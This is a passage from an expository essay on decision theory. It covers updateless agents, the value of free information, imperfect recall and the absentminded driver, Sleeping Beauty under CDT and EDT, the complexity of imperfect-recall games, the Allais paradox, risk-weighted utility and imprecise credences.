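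The same argument applies to Colin, who was worse off when Rose knew that he had learned the state, because he couldn't credibly promise to ignore his information. Suppose instead that Rose can forecast his policy and that he always carries it out. He can restore the outcome in which both get 2 by choosing Left in both states. He can do better by choosing Left in state 1 and, in state 2, choosing Middle nearly always and Left otherwise. Rose still slightly prefers Bottom, and Colin gets almost 2.5, so his information is now valuable even though Rose knows he has it.

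The condition about constant policies excludes some cases. The reader who learns the villain's name can't ignore it and enjoy the novel as before. A predictor might also fill the box only for people who don't look. In these cases, an updateless agent can have good reason to refuse to look, just as an updating agent can.

### Redescribing the states and the acts

A defender of Savage's theory could reply that these puzzles arise from a poor choice of states and acts. The states would again be "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", whose probabilities don't depend on what she does, but the acts would now be whole policies. The table gives the result for the two most important policies.

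| Policy | Forecast right (0.99) | Forecast wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | Sees "full", gets $1,000,000 | Sees "empty", gets $1,000 |
| Both always | Sees "empty", gets $1,000 | Sees "full", gets $1,001,000 |

This is an ordinary decision problem, and Savage's theory recommends the policy in the top row. Good's theorem also applies to anything she learns before she chooses a policy, provided that the predictor forecasts the policy she adopts after learning it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the predictor is right 99% of the time or 40% of the time, and can find out which. Without this information, her best policy is the one in the top row, which is worth $695,305. With it, she will always take both boxes if the predictor is right only 40% of the time, and her prior expected utility rises to $795,505.

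But the reply doesn't extend the theorem to what she learns by seeing the boxes. Good's proof divides the states among the signals, and the division must be the same for every act. Here the division depends on her policy. With the policy in the top row, she sees "full" if the forecast is right, but if she always takes both boxes, she sees "full" if it is wrong. So "full" corresponds to a set of states only after she has fixed her policy, when she has nothing left to choose.

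She could try to choose a policy after seeing the million, taking what she sees into account. The box would then be full under either policy, so taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, and she would again take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes more generally that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem where choosing a policy conditional on one's observations differs from choosing an act. The redescription therefore lets Savage's theory and Good's theorem apply to choosing a policy beforehand, but it doesn't justify any particular act once the signal has arrived.

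### Correct beliefs and the step to an act

The updating agent's beliefs are not at fault. She becomes certain that the million is there when she sees it, and certain that the coin landed tails when Omega shows her that it did, and she is right both times. An updateless agent can have the same credences.

Suppose that, after the coin lands tails, a bystander who knows nothing about Omega offers the agent a bet that costs $9 and pays $10 on tails. The updating agent buys it. So does the updateless agent, because buying the bet after tails adds ½ × $1 to her prior expected utility and affects nothing else. They disagree only about whether to pay Omega $100. The updating agent refuses because she is certain of tails and so gives the payoff on heads no weight. The updateless agent is just as certain, but she pays because she still gives that payoff its prior weight of ½.

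In these problems, then, an agent can conditionalize without loss, but judged by her prior credences, she does worse if she then takes the act her new credences favour. Keeping her old credences wouldn't be a good remedy, because she would then turn down the bystander's bet.

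## What happens when the agent forgets or cannot tell its choices apart?

In the counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do after tails affects her payoff after heads, because Omega predicts it. A poor memory can also link two choices, without any predictor. If an agent can't tell two situations apart, she can't plan to act differently in them, so changing her plan for one also changes her plan for the other. The LessWrong entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that in that problem, the link comes entirely from the driver's limited memory.

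Good's theorem and the companion result both assume that the agent meets each signal at most once and forgets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, examine what happens without this assumption. They describe memory using *information sets*, groups of points in a decision problem that the agent can't tell apart. She has *perfect recall* if, for any two points in the same information set, she reaches both through the same sequence of information sets and acts.

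The forgetful agent can also be a team or a computer program. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated two bridge partners as a single forgetful player, because neither can see the other's cards. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give examples from computing, such as a program that must delete private data after using it, or one that runs in many copies that can't communicate.

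### Forgetting what one knew

In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. She can stop and get 2, or she can continue. If she continues, she forgets what she saw and must call "left" or "right". Halpern and Pass (2022) give the payoffs in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*.

| Chance moves | Stop | Continue and call "left" | Continue and call "right" |
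|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

If she had perfect recall, she could find her best plan by working backwards. Her best call would be "left" after seeing left, which is worth 3, and "right" after seeing right, which is worth 4. Both are better than stopping, so she should always continue, and her plan would be worth 3.5. She could settle the call first because she would remember what she saw, so the best call wouldn't depend on the rest of her plan.

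If she forgets, the best call does depend on the rest of her plan, because her credence that chance moved left depends on whether she would have continued after left. She therefore has to compare whole plans. The best one is to stop after left, continue after right, and call "right", which is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. Since she continues only after right, she can infer what she saw from the fact that she is still playing. The opposite plan, continuing only after left and then calling "left", is worth 2.5.

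If chance moves left, under the best plan she stops for 2, but she would get 3 by continuing and calling "left". Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time consistent* if the agent never reaches a point where she would prefer a different plan for the rest of the problem. The best plan is not time consistent, and Halpern and Pass note that no plan seems best to her both after left and after right.

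Battigalli finds this conclusion hard to make sense of. By the time the agent makes the call, she will have forgotten that she changed her plan. She will assume that she followed it, infer that chance moved right, and call "right". Continuing after left would therefore get her −6, so she should stop as planned.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), describes an army officer who can't explain the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire. Similarly, an agent might forget a long report but remember what she decided to do about it. If so, she can get 3.5. But as Battigalli says, the description of the problem should include this possibility, and including it changes which plan is best.

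Free information can leave an agent worse off if she wrongly expects to remember her new intention. She continues after both left and right, and then can't tell which she saw. Her better call is "left", which is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 on average. If she had never seen chance's move, she would have stopped for 2, so seeing it lowers her expected payoff by 1.5, even though she conditionalized on it correctly. An agent who keeps to the best plan gains 1 from the same information.

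She may also need to remember which plan she chose. If a correct call were worth 3 and an incorrect one −6 whichever way chance moved, there would be two best plans, each worth 2.5. Halpern and Pass point out that an agent who had forgotten which one she chose wouldn't know what to call, and might prudently stop in both cases and get 2.

Forgetting one's own acts does less harm than forgetting what one saw. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if an agent never faces the same information set twice, and always remembers what she knew about chance events, then a plan is best exactly when it is time consistent. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) similarly defines "A-loss recall", in which a player loses information only by forgetting her own acts.

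### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves *absentmindedness*, meaning that the agent can pass through the same information set more than once. A driver in a bar is planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

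If he can't randomize, his best plan is to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn and his preferences are the same. Yet if his policy is to exit, he must be at the first junction, so he should continue after all.

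The problem remains if he can randomize. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his prior expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps him because it lets him act differently at two junctions he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomizing can help a single agent in this way only if she is absentminded.

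Suppose the driver adopts this plan and reaches a junction. He is certain to reach the first junction and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so it seems reasonable for his credence in being at the first to be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He now considers a new probability p for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first, this is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

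0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, changing to 1/3 is worth 1.8 to him, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3.

But if he always reasoned like this, he would have changed to 1/3 at the first junction too, and would have reached the second only a third of the time. His credence of 0.4 in being at the second depends on the plan he is about to abandon. He could instead look for a probability p of continuing that he would not want to change once his credences took it into account. His credence in being at the first junction would then be 1/(1 + p). Given that credence, the best probability of continuing for the rest of the trip is 7/6 − (1 + p)/2, which equals p only at p = 4/9.

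| Probability of continuing | How he arrives at it | Prior expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan in the bar | 1.33 |
| 4/9 | The only plan he would not revise at a junction | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Revising the best plan at a junction | 1 |

The consistent plan is still worse than the one he made in the bar. When he considers that he might be at the second junction, he takes his arrival there for granted, even though exiting more often would make it less likely. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that this may be where the standard theory fails. In Savage's theory, the state doesn't depend on the act, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he does at the first.

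The value of the trip is also puzzling. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for his prospects while in the bar, but would refuse it at a junction, where he values the same plan at 1.6. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, shows that a change like this can be reasonable. Suppose a passenger has a 1/2 chance of leaving the road at the first junction, and equal chances of leaving at the second and going on to the end. At each junction he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if he reaches the end, and he can't tell the junctions apart. A single ticket bought at the start would lose $5 on average, since the chance of winning is 1/4. But if he buys one at every junction he reaches, he gains $5 on average, because he reaches the second junction only on trips where he has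 passed the first, and a ticket bought there wins half the time.

### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). As Piccione and Rubinstein report, the three argue that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed, while recognizing that he will reason the same way at both.

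Suppose he continues with probability ⅔ at the other junction. Exiting here is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he gets an average of ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 if he is at the first junction, and 1 if he is at the second. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach themselves, calling it "modified multiselves". They find it plausible but see no reason to treat it as the only correct one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should assume that he won't do the same later in identical circumstances. They also mention Itzhak Gilboa's version, which treats the driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first. The two could settle into a pattern where one always exits and the other always continues, which would give an expected payoff of 2, more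 than the driver himself can achieve.

To show that the difficulty remains, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that the driver runs a program at each junction to choose what to do. He can accept its answer, or replace it with a program that continues with a different probability at this junction and any later one. Suppose the original program follows the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. At a junction, he values replacing the program at 1.8 and accepting its answer at 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan.

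However, being able to replace the program gives him a new option, which changes the best plan. If he replaces the program with probability q whenever he has the chance, his prior expected payoff is 4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3, which is highest at q = 1/4, where it is 1.375. So replacing the program some of the time is a good plan even when judged from the bar. It helps because the replacement carries a decision from the first junction to the second, which his memory can't do. The example therefore doesn't count against Aumann, Hart and Perry's method, under which he should depart from the original plan only once a better one is available.

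### Sleeping Beauty and the second waking

Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation combines a decision theory with a rule for *self-locating belief*, which is belief about where or when one is. It holds fixed what the driver does elsewhere, as CDT does, and gives each junction a credence in proportion to how often he reaches it. The philosopher Adam Elga made such rules a subject of debate in 2000 with the Sleeping Beauty problem, although one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples already had the same structure.

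Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be? *Thirders* say 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of her wakings would follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

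Tewolde and colleagues state a general version of each view. By the thirder rule, the agent's credence that she is at a particular point in an information set is

P(she reaches that point) / (the expected number of times she is in the set).

Beauty expects to wake 1.5 times, so her credence in heads is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The same rule gives the driver his credence of 0.6. By the *double-halfer* rule, her credence in a whole course of events that passes through the set is

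P(that course of events) / P(she is in the set at least once).

Beauty is certain to wake at least once, so her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes. It stays 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday, which is why this view is called the "double-halfer" view.

What Beauty should do depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Suppose that at each waking she can accept a bet that loses 1 if the coin landed tails and wins some amount if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she loses twice after tails. CDT counts only the current bet, while EDT counts both because accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at her other waking. The table gives the value of accepting for two different prizes.

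| How she evaluates the bet | Heads wins 1.1 | Heads wins 3 |
|---|---|---|
| From Sunday, as a policy | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| Thirder with CDT | −0.30 | +0.33 |
| Double halfer with EDT | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| Halfer with CDT | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| Thirder with EDT | −0.97 | −0.33 |

The thirder who follows CDT and the double halfer who follows EDT both agree with the Sunday plan about which bet to accept. The halfer who follows CDT accepts a bet that loses 0.45 on average, because she doesn't account for the second loss in either her credence or her decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein used a bet of this size to show that such an agent is open to a sort of "money pump". The thirder who follows EDT counts the second loss twice and turns down a good bet.

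Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver's paradox disappears for a halfer. This is easy to see if the halfer also follows EDT. He was certain to reach at least one junction, so by the double-halfer rule his credences in the three endings are the same as they were in the bar. If he treats his choice here as evidence of what he does at both junctions, he again maximizes 4p − 3p² and keeps to his planned 2/3 probability of continuing. But a halfer who follows CDT wants to change the plan. His credence in being at the first junction is 2/3, so continuing is worth 5/3 to him and exiting is worth 4/3.

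Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result about *additive* decision problems, where the total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each choice, as with ordinary bets. In these problems, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her prior expected payout, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. Strange results in other problems can come from difficulty coordinating with one's past and future selves rather than from wrong credences.

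A problem can be additive in one measure and not in another. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty bets so as to maximize the growth rate of her wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. After tails her wealth grows by a factor of (1 + f)², so the two bets multiply, but their logarithms add. On Sunday, she would choose f to maximize

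½ × log(1 − f) + ½ × 2 × log(1 + f),

and the best value is 1/3. When she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in tails and considers a single bet, she again chooses 1/3. *Sleeping Kelly* concludes that a Beauty who bets like this is consistent before and during the experiment, and that no set of bets can guarantee her a loss.

### Why the best plan stays acceptable

Tewolde and colleagues report a theorem by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that covers non-additive problems. If a plan has the highest prior expected utility, an agent carrying it out never has a reason to change her choice at any information set she reaches. This holds both for thirders who follow CDT and for double halfers who follow EDT.

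An agent who follows EDT considers changing what she does throughout one information set while keeping the rest of her plan. This change can't affect her chance of reaching the set at least once, or her payoff if she never reaches it. So, by the double-halfer rule, the change looks good to her only if it would raise her prior expected utility, and no change to the best plan can do that.

For CDT, the explanation comes from calculus. If the driver continues with probability p and reasons as a thirder, he calculates that continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of his prior expected payoff, 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the number of junctions he expects to reach. So he wants to continue more often exactly when a small increase in p would raise the expected payoff of the plan he made in the bar, and he is satisfied only at p = 2/3, where the slope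 is zero. In general, the thirder's value for an act, multiplied by the number of times she expects to be in the information set, equals the rate at which her prior expected utility rises as she makes that act more probable.

Every plan that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test, because if no change at an information set would help, no small change would either.

The theorem guarantees only that an agent who uses one of these pairings would have no reason to abandon the best plan if she were following it. She may still fail to arrive at that plan. The theorem is therefore compatible with Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), which describes a set of bets that together guarantee such a Beauty a loss.

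### Bad plans can be acceptable too

Suppose an agent must choose left or right twice, can't tell the two occasions apart, and doesn't remember the first choice when she makes the second. She gets 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. Her best plan is to go right both times.

If her plan is always to go left, CDT gives her no reason to change it. She holds her other choice fixed at left, so going left now is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. EDT does give her a reason, because going right now is evidence that she goes right both times, which is worth 2.

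Even the worst plan can pass the CDT test. If she goes right with probability r, her prior expected payoff is 2r² + (1 − r)², which is lowest at r = 1/3, where it is 2/3. Going right now is then worth ⅓ × 2 and going left is worth ⅔ × 1. These are equal, so she has no reason to change. The test depends only on the slope of her prior expected payoff, which can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

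EDT has the same difficulty if she can tell the two occasions apart but forgets what she did on the first. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this version with the same payoffs. Its EDT test lets her change her behaviour at only one information set at a time, so always going left passes. Always going left would still pass if the payoff for going right twice were 2,000, so a plan that passes can be worse than the best one by any factor. The inferior plan in the example with chance's move, worth 2.5 instead of 3, also passes both tests, because she should call "left" if she continues only after left, and should continue only after left if she is going to call "left".

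Game theorists call a plan that passes such a test an *equilibrium*, by analogy with a group of players who each do their best given what the others do. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite problem or game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in the CDT sense. But there may be no equilibrium if each player's whole plan must be the best response to the others' plans. In their example, a policeman waits for the driver either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera always catches her at the second exit. She gains nothing by randomizing at each junction, since she might end up at the second exit. If she always exits or always continues, the policeman does best to wait where she will arrive, but then she does best to switch. So whatever their plans are, at least one of them would want to change.

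### How hard is it to find a plan?

If the agent has perfect recall, a computer can find her best plan in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. Without perfect recall, her prior expected utility can be a complicated polynomial in the probabilities of her acts. Tewolde and colleagues show that one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem of this kind, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximizing a polynomial.

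Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues collect the results for a single agent in a table. The best plan may involve probabilities that are irrational numbers, so the table covers plans that are correct to within a small error.

| What the agent wants to find | With a very small error | With a moderately small error |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A plan that passes the EDT test | PLS-complete | Quick |
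| A plan that passes the CDT test | CLS-complete | Quick |

A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and most computer scientists believe its hardest members can't be solved quickly. In the first row, the question is whether any plan reaches a given expected utility. PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by making one improvement after another until none is left, though this may take a very long time. CLS contains problems that a computer can solve similarly, by following a smooth slope. Researchers think that CLS is easier than PLS, and that both are easier than NP.

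The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of acts at each information set. Without that limit, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a moderately small error, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The CDT test is easier partly because the agent needs to check only one act at a time. For the EDT test, she must also consider every way of randomizing among her acts, since a mixture can be better than her present plan even if no single act is.

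These results show that finding the best plan is harder than finding one that passes the CDT test. An agent can find a plan that passes the test by starting with any plan and making small improvements, but she may end up always going left. To be sure that no better plan exists, she has to solve the harder problem. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* notes that finding the best plan is NP-complete even without absentmindedness.

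### What is a better memory worth?

Perfect recall would raise the best expected payoff from 3 to 3.5 in the example with chance's move, and from 4/3 to 4 for the driver. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study this gain in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*. They find that it can be arbitrarily large, and relate its size to the structure of the chance events and the number of times in a row that a player can enter the same information set. They also consider how best to allocate a limited amount of extra memory.

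Savage's remark about ignoring observations applies to memories too, so perfect recall can't harm an agent acting alone who carries out her best plan. But partial improvements can be less safe. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognize the first junction but at the second couldn't tell which one he had reached. Because of this asymmetry, his information doesn't form a partition. Board studies such variants in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*. In some of them, the best plan fails Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, and a driver with more information can do worse than one with less.

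## When the best plan and the updated judgement disagree, which should the agent follow?

At a junction, the driver wanted to abandon the plan he had thought best in the bar. An agent who forgets nothing, and whom nobody predicts, can also want to abandon her plan if her preferences don't fit expected utility theory. Economists and philosophers argued about such agents for decades before anyone proposed an updateless agent, and much of the later dispute about predictors repeats their arguments.

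### A free signal in the Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but no expected-utility maximizer would. In Ahmed and Salow's version, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the payoffs are in millions of dollars.

| Number drawn | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
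| 12 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most people choose A1 over A2, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also choose A4 over A3, because A4 pays $1 million for certain. Yet the second pair differs from the first only in the last row, where both acts in a pair pay the same. If u(0) = 0, the expected utility of A1 exceeds that of A2 by 0.10 × u(5) − 0.11 × u(1), and A3 exceeds A4 by the same amount. So no utility function can make A1 better than A2 and A4 better than A3. These preferences violate Savage's independence axiom.

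Suppose the agent can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the acts in each pair pay the same and her choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, A1 and A3 both give her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and A2 and A4 both give her $1 million for certain. If she would then prefer the gamble, looking will lead her to take A3, though she now prefers A4. If she would then prefer the sure $1 million, looking will lead her to take A2, though she now prefers A1. So in at least one of the two decisions, she should want to avoid a free and accurate signal.

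In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye credits Peter Wakker with the general reason an agent might prefer not to investigate. Suppose two acts, f and g, have different payoffs only if E is true. The agent now prefers f, but would prefer g if she learned E. If she investigates E, she will get g's payoffs in every state, because she will choose g if E is true and the two acts pay the same if E is false. Since she now prefers f, she prefers not to investigate.

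Some critics think this shows that her preferences are irrational. A bookmaker could offer her A3 or A4 and charge her $1 for not hearing the signal first. If she would take A3 after hearing "11 or less", she will pay the dollar and choose A4, which she could have had for nothing. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies. One is that no such bookmakers exist, and she could avoid any who did. Another is that A4 was never available for free after the signal, because she would have taken A3. This seems right if she can't make herself take A4 after hearing the signal. The criticism therefore depends on whether an agent can carry out a plan that she no longer prefers.

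### Buchak's defence of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which Allais's choices can be rational. One can calculate an ordinary expected utility by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak replaces each probability p with r(p), where the function r represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. If u₁ is the lowest utility, u₂ the next lowest and so on, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, then the act's *risk-weighted expected utility* is

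REU = u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2.

For a cautious agent, r(p) might be p², so an improvement with a 50% chance of happening counts for only a quarter of its value. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Act | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |
| A2 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| A3 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
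| A4 | 1 |

This agent makes Allais's choices. If she learns that the number is 11 or less, the gamble on $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it to the certain million. She can foresee that looking will turn A4 into A3, and should be willing to give up almost 0.01 units of utility to avoid looking.

Ahmed and Salow explain the attraction of such preferences by extending their analogy between acts and tax regimes. Suppose the government cares about equality between citizens as well as their total income. Choosing the best regime for Alabama and the best regime for Wyoming separately may produce a very unequal country, because it ignores inequality between the two. An agent who dislikes variation between her possible outcomes has a similar reason not to evaluate a plan one signal at a time. For her, the value of a plan isn't separable, even though no predictor is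 involved.

Expected utility theory also has odd consequences. Ahmed and Salow cite a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last. If such a person always declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the theory requires her to decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. It seems sensible to decline the small bet, but not to decline the large one whatever the prize.

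Free evidence can mislead an agent into a losing bet, which is one reply to a critic who might say that refusing it is odder still. Under expected utility theory the benefits of learning always outweigh this risk, but an agent who gives more weight to bad outcomes can reach a different conclusion. Ahmed and Salow, citing Buchak, infer that one can't defend the independence axiom by appealing to the value of free evidence, since anyone who doubts the axiom has reason to doubt that value too. This removes an argument for the axiom but doesn't show that the axiom is false. Buchak has also suggested that refusing evidence seems wrong because it is a mistake from a purely epistemic point of view. According to Ahmed and Salow, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Salow argue elsewhere that someone who accepts Buchak's attitude to risk can't say this.

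### Credences without exact values

Free evidence also causes trouble for agents with *imprecise* credences, whose opinions are represented by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, each containing ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

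Her credence in black is exactly 1/2, since any shortage of black marbles in one urn means a surplus in the other. The bet therefore has an expected utility of 1. If she learns that the marble came from X, her credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, because X might contain any number of black marbles. The expected utility of the bet then ranges from −1 to 3. Learning that the marble came from Y has the same effect, which is called *dilation*.

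Suppose she follows gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Before learning which urn it is, she takes the bet. Afterwards she declines it, because its lowest expected utility is now −1 and declining gives 0. She can foresee this, so she values learning first at 0 and choosing at once at 1. By her rule, she should give up any amount less than 1 to avoid being told.

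Bradley and Steele present this as a conflict between three claims: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise credences are not irrational, and that every plausible decision rule for imprecise credences permits paying to avoid free evidence. They resolve it with a more permissive rule, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function in the set. After learning the urn, the agent may then either bet or decline. Learning and then betting is still worth 1 by all her present probabilities, so the rule doesn't rule out learning. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires her to pay to avoid free evidence.

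It still permits her to pay, for instance if she expects to decline the bet after learning. Bradley and Steele accept this, and prefer rules that permit the refusal over rules that require it. Their result makes the conflict milder, but someone who thinks such payments are always irrational will want a rule that forbids them.

### Two requirements that can conflict

Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later preferences to agree with her original plan. Economists also discuss a condition called *consequentialism*, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* defines it as the condition that the agent's preferences at any point depend only on the remaining uncertainty and the payoffs she might still get, not on her past choices or the payoffs she has missed.

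Dynamic consistency and consequentialism both sound reasonable, and together they imply the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts, f and g, pay the same if E is false. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f to g now exactly when she would prefer f to g after learning E. By consequentialism, her preference after learning E doesn't depend on what the acts would have paid if E were false. So her preference now can't depend on those payoffs either. But in Allais's problem, people reverse their preference when the payoff for numbers above 11 changes from nothing to a million. Anyone who does this must violate at least one of the conditions.

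If the agent satisfies both conditions and the rest of Savage's axioms, she maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved this connection, which economists had relied on without an explicit proof in a fully subjective setting. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had shown that dynamic consistency leads to Bayesian updating even without Savage's sure-thing principle. According to Siniscalchi, one can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and complete freedom in how people respond to unknown probabilities, but not all three.

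Galanis identifies the half of dynamic consistency that matters for the value of free information. It applies to any two acts, f and g, that differ only if E is true, and requires that if the agent would prefer f to g after learning E, she already prefers f to g. Galanis proves that, for a broad class of preferences, this half holds exactly when more information is never worse for her than less. The result doesn't need the other half, which requires that her present preferences survive learning E.

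Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their example is an urn of 120 balls, with 40 black and 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent's probability for red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12, and she ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff. She prefers a bet that pays 1 on black, which is worth 1/3 to her, to the same bet on red, which is worth 1/4. But if both bets also pay 1 on yellow, she prefers the bet on red or yellow, which is worth 2/3 because 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow. The bet on black or yellow is worth 7/12.

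Before she chooses, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. Suppose she hears that it isn't. If she conditionalizes every probability function in her set, black is worth at least 4/9 and red at least 3/7, so she bets on black whatever yellow would have paid. This conflicts with her original preference when yellow pays 1.

Hanany and Klibanoff instead let her conditionalize only some of the probability functions, chosen so that her original plan still looks best. If yellow would have paid nothing, her new probability for black ranges from 1/2 to 4/7, and she bets on black. If yellow would have paid 1, it ranges from 4/9 to 1/2, and she is willing to bet on red as planned. She could use the same set in both cases by making the probability exactly 1/2. But if she can also choose a safe option that pays 19/36 whenever the ball isn't yellow, the two sets no longer overlap, so she must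 update differently on the same news.

This is a serious drawback, because she has learned the same thing about the ball in both cases, which differ only in a payment she knows she won't get. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein complain that such an agent distorts her beliefs to fit her plan. Siniscalchi replies that giving up consequentialism means letting beliefs depend on the plan in this way, so the dependence can't count as an independent objection. He still finds it troubling that the same information could leave someone with a different degree of uncertainty. If the aim is only to keep to the plan, she could leave her beliefs alone and refuse to act on her new preference.

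### Foreseeing one's choice or sticking to the plan

Agents who pay to avoid evidence use *sophisticated choice*. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will prefer after each signal and picks the best of the plans she would carry out. An agent who practises *resolute choice* picks the plan that is best at the start and carries it out even if she later prefers something else.

Siniscalchi defends the sophisticated agent against the charge that she dislikes information. He points out that when she looks at the evidence, she both learns something and leaves the choice to her later preferences. The urn example shows how to separate these effects.

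Suppose the agent can bet on "black or yellow", worth 7/12, or on "red or yellow", worth 2/3. Finding out whether the ball is yellow is no use to her, since both bets pay 1 if it is. But if she hears "not yellow", she will choose "black or yellow", which lowers the value of her plan from 2/3 to 7/12. She loses this 1/12 only because she cannot commit herself to "red or yellow" in advance.

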